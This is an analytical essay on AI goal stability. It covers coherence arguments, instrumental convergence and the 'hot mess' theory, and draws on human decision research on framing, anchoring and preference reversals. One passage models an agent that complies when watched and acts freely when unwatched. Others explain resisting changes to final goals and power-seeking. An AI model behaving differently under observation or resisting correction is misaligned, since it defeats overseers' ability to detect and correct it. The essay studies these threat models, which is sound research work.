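# Context-bound incoherence and stable goals in AI systems

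## What it means for a goal to stay fixed while judgments change

Context-bound incoherence is a pattern in which the judgments of a person, an animal or an AI system are consistent within any one situation but conflict across situations. A lawyer may refuse to give up an hour of her working day for less than $200, then queue for an hour on Saturday to save $10 on a kettle. Yet she may still pursue one goal, such as becoming a judge, for thirty years. AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system could likewise keep a fixed goal while its judgments change between settings. Much of the disagreement arises because they use the word "coherent" to mean different things.

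The question matters because a familiar argument for catastrophic risk holds that intelligence leads to consistent goals, and consistent goals lead to seeking power. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) sets it out in four steps. First, people build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, further improvement, by people or by the machines themselves, makes them far more intelligent than any human or institution. Third, these machines are extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal their programming or training gave them. Fourth, if that goal differs even slightly from human values, the result is disaster, because overthrowing governments or seizing resources is a useful intermediate step in many plans.

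He objects to the claim about effectiveness because it assumes that a very intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in its behavior than any human or human institution. He doubts this. A machine can be misaligned (at odds with what people want from it) because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no consistent goal at all. In the second case, he expects harms closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a takeover.

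So the argument seems to stop applying, partway through, to a system whose judgments change with the setting. Whether it does depends on how much consistency, and what kind, the argument's step to power requires.

### Goals and the consistency they need

A goal, in the sense that matters for risk, is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about across many situations, including those where the usual route is blocked. A courier has the goal of delivering a parcel if she takes another street when the bridge is closed and phones when nobody answers the door. She can have this goal without being able to state it, and her opinions about parcels can change from day to day. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more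 likely. Most of the dispute about shifting judgments concerns the difference between these two definitions.

The stricter idea has a mathematical form. A utility function gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the higher number. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total, its expected utility:

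EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Suppose two agents are each offered a choice between a certain $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The first agent's utility is the number of dollars, so it values the toss at 0.5 × 100 = 50 and gambles. The second agent's utility is the square root of the dollars, so it values the certain $40 at about 6.3 and the toss at 0.5 × 10 = 5, and takes the $40. Both agents are coherent, because coherence is the degree to which choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, whichever ranking that is. An agent would be incoherent if it gambled when the offer came by email but took the cash when the same offer came by phone.

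Context is anything about a situation or its presentation that can change a judgment without changing what is at stake, such as the wording of an offer, the order of the options, or whether the offer comes by email or phone. If the caller were a known swindler, the stakes would be different, so giving him a different answer would not be incoherent.

Without that proviso, nothing counts as incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from the research group Grace writes for, makes this point and credits it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, since the agent could rate that history above every other. An agent that lies on the ground twitching is coherent if it prefers that exact series of twitches. Likewise, the email gambler becomes coherent if we treat money won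 by email as a different good from money won by phone. So calling an agent incoherent is meaningful only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes count.

The argument from goals to power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form. Some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine built to count the grains of sand on a beach and one built to calculate digits of pi have different goals, but each will do better if it continues to exist. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and adds that more intelligent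 agents are more likely to recognize such means. Others have since tried to prove formal versions of the claim about power.

The thesis is about reasons, though, and an agent can have a reason without acting on it. Grace (2022) builds an objection on this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). She grants that full utility maximization quickly produces an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be cubes could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they conflict once both projects might fail for lack of energy. Yet a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. She calls such systems pseudo-agents and counts every physically possible goal-directed thing among them, because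 exact utility maximization requires more computation than anything could carry out.

Some pseudo-agents are much weaker than people, such as Grace's imagined machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of rules like "if body is in hallway, move North." It never looks for a new way of tidying, and nothing in it would lead it to make itself more consistent. It does badly on the definition of a goal, because any obstacle its designers failed to foresee will stop it. The courier may be full of contradictions, but she does well because she finds another way when the usual one fails. Counting their inconsistencies would miss this difference, and the kind of inconsistency matters too.

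### Random variation between runs

Put the same question to a language model twice and the answers can differ. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. With scores z, the usual formula gives token i the probability

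P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Near zero the highest-scoring token almost always wins; at higher settings the draws spread out. An early draw of "However" in place of "Yes" alters the input for every later token, so two runs that part at the third word can reach opposite conclusions.

Sohl-Dickstein observes that when large language models behave unexpectedly, the behavior is sensitive to "seemingly minor details of prompt phrasing, sampling technique, and random seed". Phrasing changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, while the sampling technique and the seed (the number that starts off the random draws) act on a fixed set of probabilities. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 70 of 100 runs under one wording of a medical case and in 30 of 100 under another wording with the same facts. The variation within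 each hundred runs is random, and the gap between 70 and 30 is an effect of context. Anyone who runs each wording only once cannot tell the two apart.

An agent can make progress toward a fixed goal despite a lot of random variation, provided it can undo its mistakes. If each step moves a project one unit forward with probability 0.6 and one unit back with probability 0.4, average progress is 0.2 units a step. Over 20 steps, there is about a one in four chance of no net progress. Over 10,000 steps, the expected total is 2,000 units, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that figure) of about 98. The longer run is more reliable because expected progress grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread from independent errors grows only with its square root.

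This arithmetic fails when mistakes are irreversible. If every step carries a 1% chance of an error that ends the project, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, however well the other steps go. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance between repeated attempts. It finds that combining several samples reduces this variance, as theory predicts, but warns that doing so may be impractical for an agent whose actions nobody can reverse.

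### Judgments that conflict between contexts

Unlike random variation, context-bound incoherence has a pattern that can be exploited, which is easiest to see with money. Suppose an agent values an hour of its time at $60 when it is at work and at $25 when it is on holiday. Every trade is for one hour of free time in the following month, so the hours are interchangeable. At work the agent buys such an hour for $50, and on holiday it sells one for $30.

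| Context | Value it puts on the hour | Trade | Gain as it judges then | Change in hours | Change in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | $60 | buys for $50 | $10 | +1 | −$50 |
| On holiday | $25 | sells for $30 | $5 | −1 | +$30 |
| Whole round | | | $15 | 0 | −$20 |

By its own reckoning the agent has gained $15, but it has the same free time as before and $20 less. Its choices are consistent within each context, since those at work fit the utility function "money plus $60 an hour" and those on holiday fit "money plus $25 an hour". No single value for the hour fits both trades, and an agent with any fixed value between $30 and $50 would refuse both.

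A trading partner who spotted the pattern could repeat the round until the agent ran out of money. This is called a money pump, and the threat of such losses is a standard reason to expect that agents will face pressure to be consistent. But the agent never pays more than $60 or accepts less than $25, so it can lose at most $35 a round.

Suppose the agent also earns $200 a round from work unrelated to these trades. After losing $20 to the trades, it saves $180 a round. If its goal is to save $18,000, it gets there in 100 rounds, while a consistent agent with the same income would need 90. The conflict between its judgments delays it by ten rounds but doesn't change its goal. Its savings would stop growing only if a partner took it through the losing pair of trades ten times for every $200 it earned.

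This calculation assumes that the agent values the $200 in both contexts. If it saved for a house at work but gave everything away on principle on holiday, the disagreement would be about the goal itself, and no amount of income would make the plan work. AI Impacts argues more generally that something that sometimes pushes for an outcome and sometimes against it changes the world less than something that always pushes the same way. Its milder example is a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If the creature became consistent, it would be more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would waste a little less but otherwise be much the same.

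Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather face great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday arrives he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. Bostrom argues that such a man could still be excellent at planning and means-ends reasoning. The case also illustrates a conflict confined to one context, since the man's indifference leads to suffering on Tuesdays but need hardly affect his career if he can work on the other days of the week.

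### Circular preferences, drift, and parts that pull apart

Some preferences conflict even when the context stays the same. AI Impacts describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple) would require u(apple) to be larger than itself. The agent will pay a tiny sum each time to swap its apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, ending up with the fruit it started with and less money.

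The agent with two prices for an hour seems to have cyclic preferences to an observer who keeps no record of contexts. It willingly buys an extra hour for $50 and then willingly sells it for $30, though it would rather have the lost $20 back. Settling on one price removes this conflict, but a local fix to a true cycle may not make an agent any more coherent. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is exactly as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that such futile repairs are rarer than useful ones, but says she does not know.

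How much circular preferences harm a goal depends on whether they affect the choices needed to reach it. A builder with circular tastes in fruit can still build houses, but one who prefers brick to timber, timber to stone and stone to brick may keep switching materials and never finish a wall.

Drift is a change over time in what an agent pursues. An agent that drifts can be fully coherent on any given day and still never reach its original goal. Someone who sets out north and turns one degree to the right with every step will face east after 90 steps and be back where she started after 360. If each one-degree turn were instead equally likely to be left or right, she would typically face within about 19 degrees of north after 360 steps. Small errors in a constant direction do far more harm than errors of the same size that partly cancel. In AI systems, goal drift means a gradual departure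 from an assigned goal during a long task.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them then. He calls this goal-content integrity and confines it to final goals, since any competent planner will revise its subgoals as it learns more. He also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal so that others will trust it, or discard part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. He notes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

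The most destructive arrangement is one in which parts of a single system push the same outcome in opposite directions. AI Impacts observes that two people who keep swapping places at the wheel and want to go to different towns will not get far toward either. A company that cycles through three chief executives will not get far either if one tries to expand into textiles the week before the next cuts everything outside the core business. Each driver and each executive may be consistent. The parts can even be one person at different times. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong post that attacks the paper by Hägele and colleagues, gives the example of someone who makes a commitment, abandons it, and makes it again, even though their record shows they won't keep it.

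The same commenter distinguishes this from a milder failure. If a student learns a piece of mathematics without connecting it to the rest of what she knows, the new knowledge and the old don't help each other. What she already knew hasn't got worse, but she misses the improvement that connecting them would have brought.

Context-bound incoherence can slow progress toward a goal or cancel that progress. An agent that prices an hour of time differently in two contexts wastes a little money, but it still works to increase its savings in both. A system that builds something in one context and dismantles it in the next undoes its own work. To tell which case applies, an observer has to look at what the conflicting judgments are about, because counting the conflicts does not distinguish the two.

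### Variation that serves a goal

A system can behave regularly without having a goal, or irregularly without being incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the variance-based measure because it rates a rock as extremely coherent, along with a broken model that returns the same answer whatever the input. The criticism is a little loose for the rock, since an error needs a target and nobody has said what the rock should have done, but it holds for the broken model. The ranking definition does no better, because a rock's behavior is consistent with a utility function that ranks lying still highest. A rock still has no goal, since nothing in it works to bring it back when it is kicked downhill.

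A thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense. It keeps a room at 68 degrees on cold nights and mild ones, running the boiler longer if somebody opens a window, but if the gas is cut off it has no other way to heat the room. When Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* appeared on LessWrong, a commenter objected that its notion of coherence favors simple stimulus-response behavior, and pointed out that one of its graphs puts a thermostat in the corner for supercoherent, unintelligent things. Grace puts the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. A little further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows, and at the far end is a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to hold the room at 68 degrees. The preferred temperature is the same across the spectrum, but the system has more and more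 ways of reaching it, which is what would worry the people around it.

A chess player might open with her king's pawn in one game and her queen's pawn in the next, from the same starting position and against the same opponent. Suppose her opponent has time to prepare for only one of the two openings, and that she averages 0.4 points against a prepared opponent and 0.6 against an unprepared one. If she always plays the king's pawn, he prepares for it and she averages 0.4. If she chooses by coin toss, she averages 0.5 whichever opening he prepares for. Her ranking of outcomes stays the same throughout, with a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and varying her opening is the best way to pursue a win.

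Game theorists call a randomized choice of this sort a mixed strategy, and in many games the best play for both sides, the Nash equilibrium, consists of mixed strategies. In the 2026 discussion, one commenter objected that the variance-based measure would seem to class a perfect player as heavily incoherent because she plays differently from game to game. The objection holds when moves are scored against a fixed "correct" move, but it is weaker when the score is the result of the game. The commenter also mentions search and exploration, where varied behavior may be highly structured, and creative writing, where a model that never varied would be nearly useless.

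In the last, less innocent case, an agent behaves differently when people are watching because its goal requires it. Suppose that acting freely is worth 10 to the agent if unseen, behaving as its overseers wish is worth 3, and being caught acting freely is worth 0 because they shut it down. With the same utility function, the agent behaves as they wish when observed, because 3 is more than 0, and acts freely when unobserved, because 10 is more than 3.

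An agent with a fixed goal may act differently when it is observed because observation changes the consequences of its actions. A log of those actions might look like context-bound incoherence, in which context changes a judgment even though the stakes stay the same. Telling the two apart from outside takes an experiment that varies the features that affect consequences separately from those that don't. If rewording a request changes the behavior as much as removing the overseer does, the system is probably just sensitive to its input. If the behavior shifts only when detection would have bad consequences for the system, a steady goal becomes the better explanation.

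Sohl-Dickstein finds some comfort in incoherence because it should be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent and subtly misaligned system may seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverge. The 2026 post's author is less comforted, believing that deceptive schemers look incoherent but friendly while people are measuring them. A commenter replied that there are reasons to expect schemers to vary little and none to expect the same of systems that merely make mistakes, and asked for an argument rather than an assertion. The commenter is probably right about repeated trials under identical conditions, since an agent with a fixed goal and a clear best move has little reason to vary. But the relevant comparison is between watched and unwatched conditions, and tests that all take place under observation cover only the watched condition.

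### Relative and absolute coherence

Several of these puzzles arise because "coherence" has two meanings, and another commenter in the 2026 discussion proposed separate names for them. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of those parts would allow. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all.

Capability and coherence can move in opposite directions. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and uses them fairly well to get fed and get to sleep. The commenter, as an adult, can do vastly more but reports leaving value "massively on the table all over the place". The commenter also describes Google as more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. Similarly, someone who crams a textbook can solve its problems without seeing how its theorems relate to anything else she knows,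 so she becomes better at mathematics while her knowledge becomes less integrated.

In the rough formula in Sohl-Dickstein's essay, the capability a system applies to an objective is about equal to its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A small firm with 100 units of capability and a coherent fraction of 0.9 applies 90 units, while a sprawling firm with 1,000 units and a fraction of 0.4 applies 400. The agent with two prices for an hour keeps $180 of every $200, so its fraction is 0.9. The fraction corresponds loosely to relative coherence and the product is closer to absolute coherence, although he uses neither term. He says people can and should find out by experiment which factor dominates as systems grow.

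The commenter thinks the fraction is the wrong way to judge risk. A nematode may be more coherent than a human, and a human more coherent than the first system substantially smarter than humans, but a young civilization of orcas would still be best off with the nematode as a neighbor and worst off with the AI. So it is probably a serious mistake to treat evidence that the first superhuman AI will be relatively incoherent as a good argument against AI risk. The commenter also disagrees with the many people on LessWrong who assume that systems become better and better at pursuing a single goal. That seems a contrived way to describe people, who have projects, improve at them, and take up new ones that need not fit the old.

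Another participant called the distinction moot in practice, since AI companies are deliberately training systems to sustain a course of action over long periods, and no system can solve new problems by chaining together old solutions unless it can do that. This is hard to dispute as a claim about absolute coherence, which long tasks need, but it does not follow that relative coherence has to rise as well. A third participant pointed out that an agent has limited effort, and whatever it spends on becoming more coherent is not spent on pursuing its goals. Agent A may be more intelligent but less coherent than agent B and still be able to disempower B permanently, in which case A could make itself more coherent but does not have to.

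That participant adds a qualification: the more unbounded an agent's values, the more worthwhile it is to do the tidying first. Suppose the agent with two prices for an hour would need an afternoon to work out a single price, and could otherwise earn $200 in that time. Having a single price saves it $20 a round, so the work pays for itself after ten rounds. An agent with eight rounds left should keep both prices, but one with plans for the next thousand rounds would save $20,000 and should do the work immediately.

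## How people with biased judgments still pursue goals

Few people settle on a single price for an hour of their time, so human behavior shows how an agent fares when it leaves its conflicting judgments unresolved. Psychologists have documented these conflicts since around 1970, and a smaller group of researchers has tried to find out how much harm they do.

### Wording, questions and starting numbers

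In the best-known demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of that group chose the certain option.

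Caution and daring are both reasonable, but the programs were the same under both wordings. If the two groups were alike, at least half of such students (72 minus 22 percent) would choose certainty under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Klein and colleagues (2014) reran the problem with more than 6,000 participants in the Many Labs replication project and found the same shift at roughly half its original strength. Its meaning is less settled, because some psychologists, including Sher and McKenzie, question whether two logically equivalent descriptions give a reader the same information. The sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so someone who reads it as "at least 200" is considering a better program than someone who reads that 400 will die. A reader who understands the wordings this way can choose differently under each without being incoherent.

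A conflict between judgments is harder to explain away when the same person sees the same gamble twice. In three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*) offered pairs of bets to 261 male undergraduates. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other had a smaller chance of winning a larger sum. For example, the first might give 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1, and the second 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. On average the first pays about $3.86 and the second about $3.85. The students chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately. Many who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

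People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to how people work out a price. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward for everything else, usually too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. According to the transcript of Lichtenstein's interview with one student after the experiment, he had three times chosen a bet that paid 386 points on average over one that paid 385. He priced the bet he chose at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. Random variation might explain the spread from 500 to 650, but he priced the rejected bet higher every time. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

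The economists Grether and Plott (1979) also found reversals when they paid participants real money. Experience of gambling did not remove the reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lost money on average.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for products. Fifty-five MBA students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine, and were asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that could commit them to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for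 the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the lesser one.

The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so the researchers next used something people could judge for themselves, a 30-second high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing it, some of the 132 participants at MIT considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and a control group saw no sum. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On average, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents, the 10-cent group about 40, and the control group about 44. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, in much the same proportions. The groups' payments did not converge over nine rounds, or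 in another experiment with sounds and payments ten times as large.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. The first decision picks a point in that range, perhaps arbitrarily, and later decisions stay consistent with it. They use "coherence" to mean only that people respond sensibly to noticeable differences, such as a longer sound, which is a weaker condition than ranking all outcomes consistently. In a further experiment, 44 people saw the sums 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each paired with a different unpleasant sound. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same sums, but those who started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started at 10.

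The starting number changed how much money people wanted for listening to the scream, but not where they ranked it among nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. It also had no clear effect on whether they preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vise. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment and found a much weaker effect, so the size of the effect is in doubt.

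### The same person in different situations

These experiments observed people on a single occasion. Personality psychologists spent decades debating whether people behave consistently across occasions. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of traits such as honesty and found that people's behavior in one situation rarely correlated above about 0.30 with their behavior in another. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it is no help at all.) Knowing that a student arrived punctually for lectures would be little help in predicting whether she returned library books on time.

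Seymour Epstein (1979) replied that a single act is a poor measurement of a person, much as a single exam question is a poor measurement of a student. If single observations correlate at r, then averages of k observations each should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single observations correlate at 0.2, two averages of 20 observations each should correlate at about 0.83. Epstein had people keep daily records of what they felt and did, and averages over many days agreed with each other far better than single days did.

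The reply shows that people have stable averages, but an average discards whatever depends on the situation, and Mischel came to think that part was just as characteristic of a person. He and Yuichi Shoda proposed describing people by "if-then" profiles. With Jack Wright, they recorded children's behavior through a summer at a residential camp. One child might be more aggressive than most when an adult warned him and less aggressive than most when another child approached him, while a second child had the opposite profile. These profiles recurred to a fair degree over the summer. Each child's behavior varied with the situation in a regular way, which is close to context-bound incoherence in judgments.

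William Fleeson (2001) had students report several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they had just been behaving. On traits such as extraversion, the typical student's behavior varied over that time at least as much as students' averages differed from one another. But each student's average over half of the reports closely matched their average over the other half.

Economic preferences seem to follow a similar pattern. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested choice tasks that measure how people weigh risks and delays. People's results were very stable over time and consistent with the financial decisions they reported, but had little connection with their decisions in other areas of life. For example, someone who is consistently cautious with investments can still regularly ride a motorcycle recklessly.

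A stable average does not amount to having a goal, though. A student who studies on 60 percent of evenings, year after year, may still skip studying the night before an important exam. To have the goal of passing, she would need to notice when she is falling behind and do something about it. That is easier if her inconsistencies do little harm.

### What contradictions cost

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They use "coherence" broadly, for any rule of internal consistency in logic, probability or choice. They found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed a person being continually exploited through circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on reversals between choosing and pricing, only four tested whether a reversal left anyone worse off. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing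 list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten studies and thought only one was worth a closer look.

The four studies of cost used arbitrage, in which a trader profits from someone's conflicting prices. Suppose a woman would choose lottery ticket A over lottery ticket B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. She has $2 and buys B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. She swaps B for A, since she prefers A, and then sells A for $3. She has lost her $2 and has no ticket, and the trader can repeat the cycle. In one experiment, 33 percent of participants' responses were reversals like hers at the start. The rate fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage and below 5 percent after the ninth. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still made reversals after three rounds.

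Arkes and colleagues conclude that incoherence seldom does people harm and that they learn to avoid it when it does. They admit that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show there is none, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. Four studies are also weak support for the claim about learning, and their conditions made learning easier because the loss was immediate and recurred in the same form. Someone who misjudges a mortgage may have only one chance in thirty years to learn from the mistake.

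Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. The internal consistency of their probability estimates had zero correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. A person can be consistent in wrongly believing that a treatment is useless, and can die as a result.

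The best evidence that incoherence does harm comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems, each asking them to split a budget between two accounts with different prices. A random draw with even odds decided which account would pay out. The researchers then checked whether any single utility function could explain all 25 of a person's choices and, if none could, measured how far the choices were from fitting one.

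Suppose a woman has a budget of 100 in each of two rounds. In the first, she picks allocation X, which costs 100, although allocation Y would have cost only 90. In the second, at different prices, she picks Y for 100, although X would have cost only 95. The first choice implies that she prefers X to Y, and the second implies the opposite. Cutting her budgets by 5 percent removes the contradiction, because X then no longer costs less than her second-round budget, so her consistency score is 0.95. The average score in the experiment was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to make the choices consistent.

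Choi and colleagues then compared the consistency score of whoever managed each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Among households with similar income, education and other characteristics, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Adding earlier years' income barely changed the result, but the association was weaker when they measured wealth in euros instead of on a logarithmic scale. Other measures of ability from the experiment and the survey could not replace the consistency score, because they either did not help predict wealth or had little correlation with that score.

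The study cannot establish whether consistent choice makes people rich, and a high consistency score does not guarantee good judgment. Someone who puts every point into the same account in every round scores a perfect 1, even though that account is often the more expensive of two with equal odds. When the researchers also penalized such wasteful choices, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

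Nitsch and colleagues (2022) later examined this kind of score in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total and found its reliability moderate to poor, mainly because people's scores differ so little. Unreliable measures usually make a real link look weaker than it is, so this problem alone does not undermine the finding about wealth, but it is a reason not to trust any one person's score.

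In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used scanner data to compare people's consistency in experiments with their consistency in supermarket purchases. They found no correlation between the supermarket scores and the scores from risky choices. This is a bigger problem for Choi and colleagues, who had interpreted their own consistency scores as a sign of an ability that applies across many kinds of decision. Both studies fit better with a narrower reading, in which the experiment measures a skill at trading off money and risk that helps people build wealth but does not carry over to buying groceries.

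Even if inconsistency causes the wealth gap, the gap is moderate. If one household has €100,000, a similar household whose financial manager scores one standard deviation lower on consistency would have about €85,000. On this evidence, inconsistency would slow people's saving without stopping it.

### What holds a goal in place

If inconsistency slows people down so little, something must keep their mistakes from accumulating. Feedback helps when it shows people what they have lost, as it did within minutes in the arbitrage experiments. Ariely and colleagues ran an auction for their unpleasant sounds that gave people plenty of information but didn't show them their losses. Everyone saw everyone else's bids, and the bids within each group moved closer together, toward whatever value the group's starting number had suggested. People in groups that started from 10 cents earned an average of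 8 cents a sound, while those in groups that started from $1 earned 59 cents. Nobody in the lower-paid groups could tell that other groups were earning seven times as much.

Feedback therefore works only if a person's surroundings make losses visible and the person learns from them. A lawyer who hopes to become a judge sees her losses in poor exam results and rejected applications. If she had only the opinions of colleagues who shared her mistakes, she might become more confident without getting closer to her goal.

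Commitments depend more on the person. Ariely and colleagues remark that someone who remembered all her earlier choices, and accepted that preferences should not be circular, would never make circular choices. Her choices would be consistent even if the first had been arbitrary. Careers can also start with an arbitrary choice. The future judge may have chosen law because the queue to enroll in history was longer, but by her fifth year she has passed exams and made friends in the profession, and she takes these into account in each new decision. The arbitrary start doesn't make her goal less stable, but it does make the goal a poor guide to what would have suited her best.

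Plans can even make use of sensitivity to context. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans of the form "if I am in situation X, I will do Y" and found that people who made them were substantially more likely to reach their goals. Someone who plans to revise as soon as she sits down on the evening train uses the train as her cue to start, so it won't matter much that she may feel quite differently about revision at other times of day. Choi and colleagues cite longer-term evidence from Ameriks and others, who attribute an important part of the variation in household wealth to differences in how well people plan.

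Other supports are almost entirely external to the person. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands belongs to the public pension system, and most workers also have a pension through their employer. A Dutch worker with no consistent view of the future still builds up a retirement income because his employer and a pension fund save for him. Choi and colleagues had to leave pensions out of their wealth figures, so they measured the effect of inconsistency only on wealth that people had some discretion over.

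Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how much a procedure can change legal judgments. The participants, 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students, read two rape cases in which a DNA match was the evidence against the defendant. Some of the material gave the test's accuracy as conditional probabilities, and some gave it as mathematically equivalent counts, such as how many people in 100,000 would match without being the source. With probabilities, 45 percent of the professionals and 55 percent of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 32 and 33 percent with counts. A court that always required counts would treat defendants more equally, even if its judges remained as susceptible to wording as before.

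Institutions can also push people away from their goals. Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia, followed the evidence, which did not support routine PSA tests for prostate cancer. After he explained the benefits and harms, one patient declined the test and later died of the disease. The family sued, and the court found Merenstein's residency program liable for a million dollars. From then on he recommended the test to every male patient, although he had not changed his mind about the evidence.

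The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people reconsider their judgments. Many studies found fewer preference reversals when people played for real rewards instead of hypothetical ones. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) saw no decline over six contests with real money, and the tenfold payments in the scream experiment did not remove the effect of the starting number. Reversals fell most reliably when people suffered a loss they could trace to their own inconsistency, since people can't learn from high stakes alone that they have priced a bet wrongly.

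No one could recheck all of their beliefs, either. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Checking those 3,000 beliefs against one another for contradictions means comparing 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they calculate. That is still too long, and it would find only contradictions between two beliefs at a time. People have to choose which inconsistencies to repair, and they learn where to look from a visible loss or a broken promise.

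### From people to other agents

The inference from people to other kinds of agent depends on three claims: people judge inconsistently, they pursue long-term goals anyway, and whatever makes this possible is also available to non-human agents.

The evidence for inconsistency is strong, although some choices that look inconsistent are not. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which Mr. Polite declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. His choices look contradictory if we consider only the apples, but he follows the same rule of manners in both cases. The kind of inconsistency people show matters more for the inference. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, starting numbers changed what people would pay, but people still valued the keyboard more than the trackball. An agent whose ranking of outcomes changed as readily as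 people's prices do would be more like the students in the disease problem, who reversed their preference between two programs. People do make such reversals, but nobody has shown that a person can sustain a career despite making many of them on the choices that matter to it.
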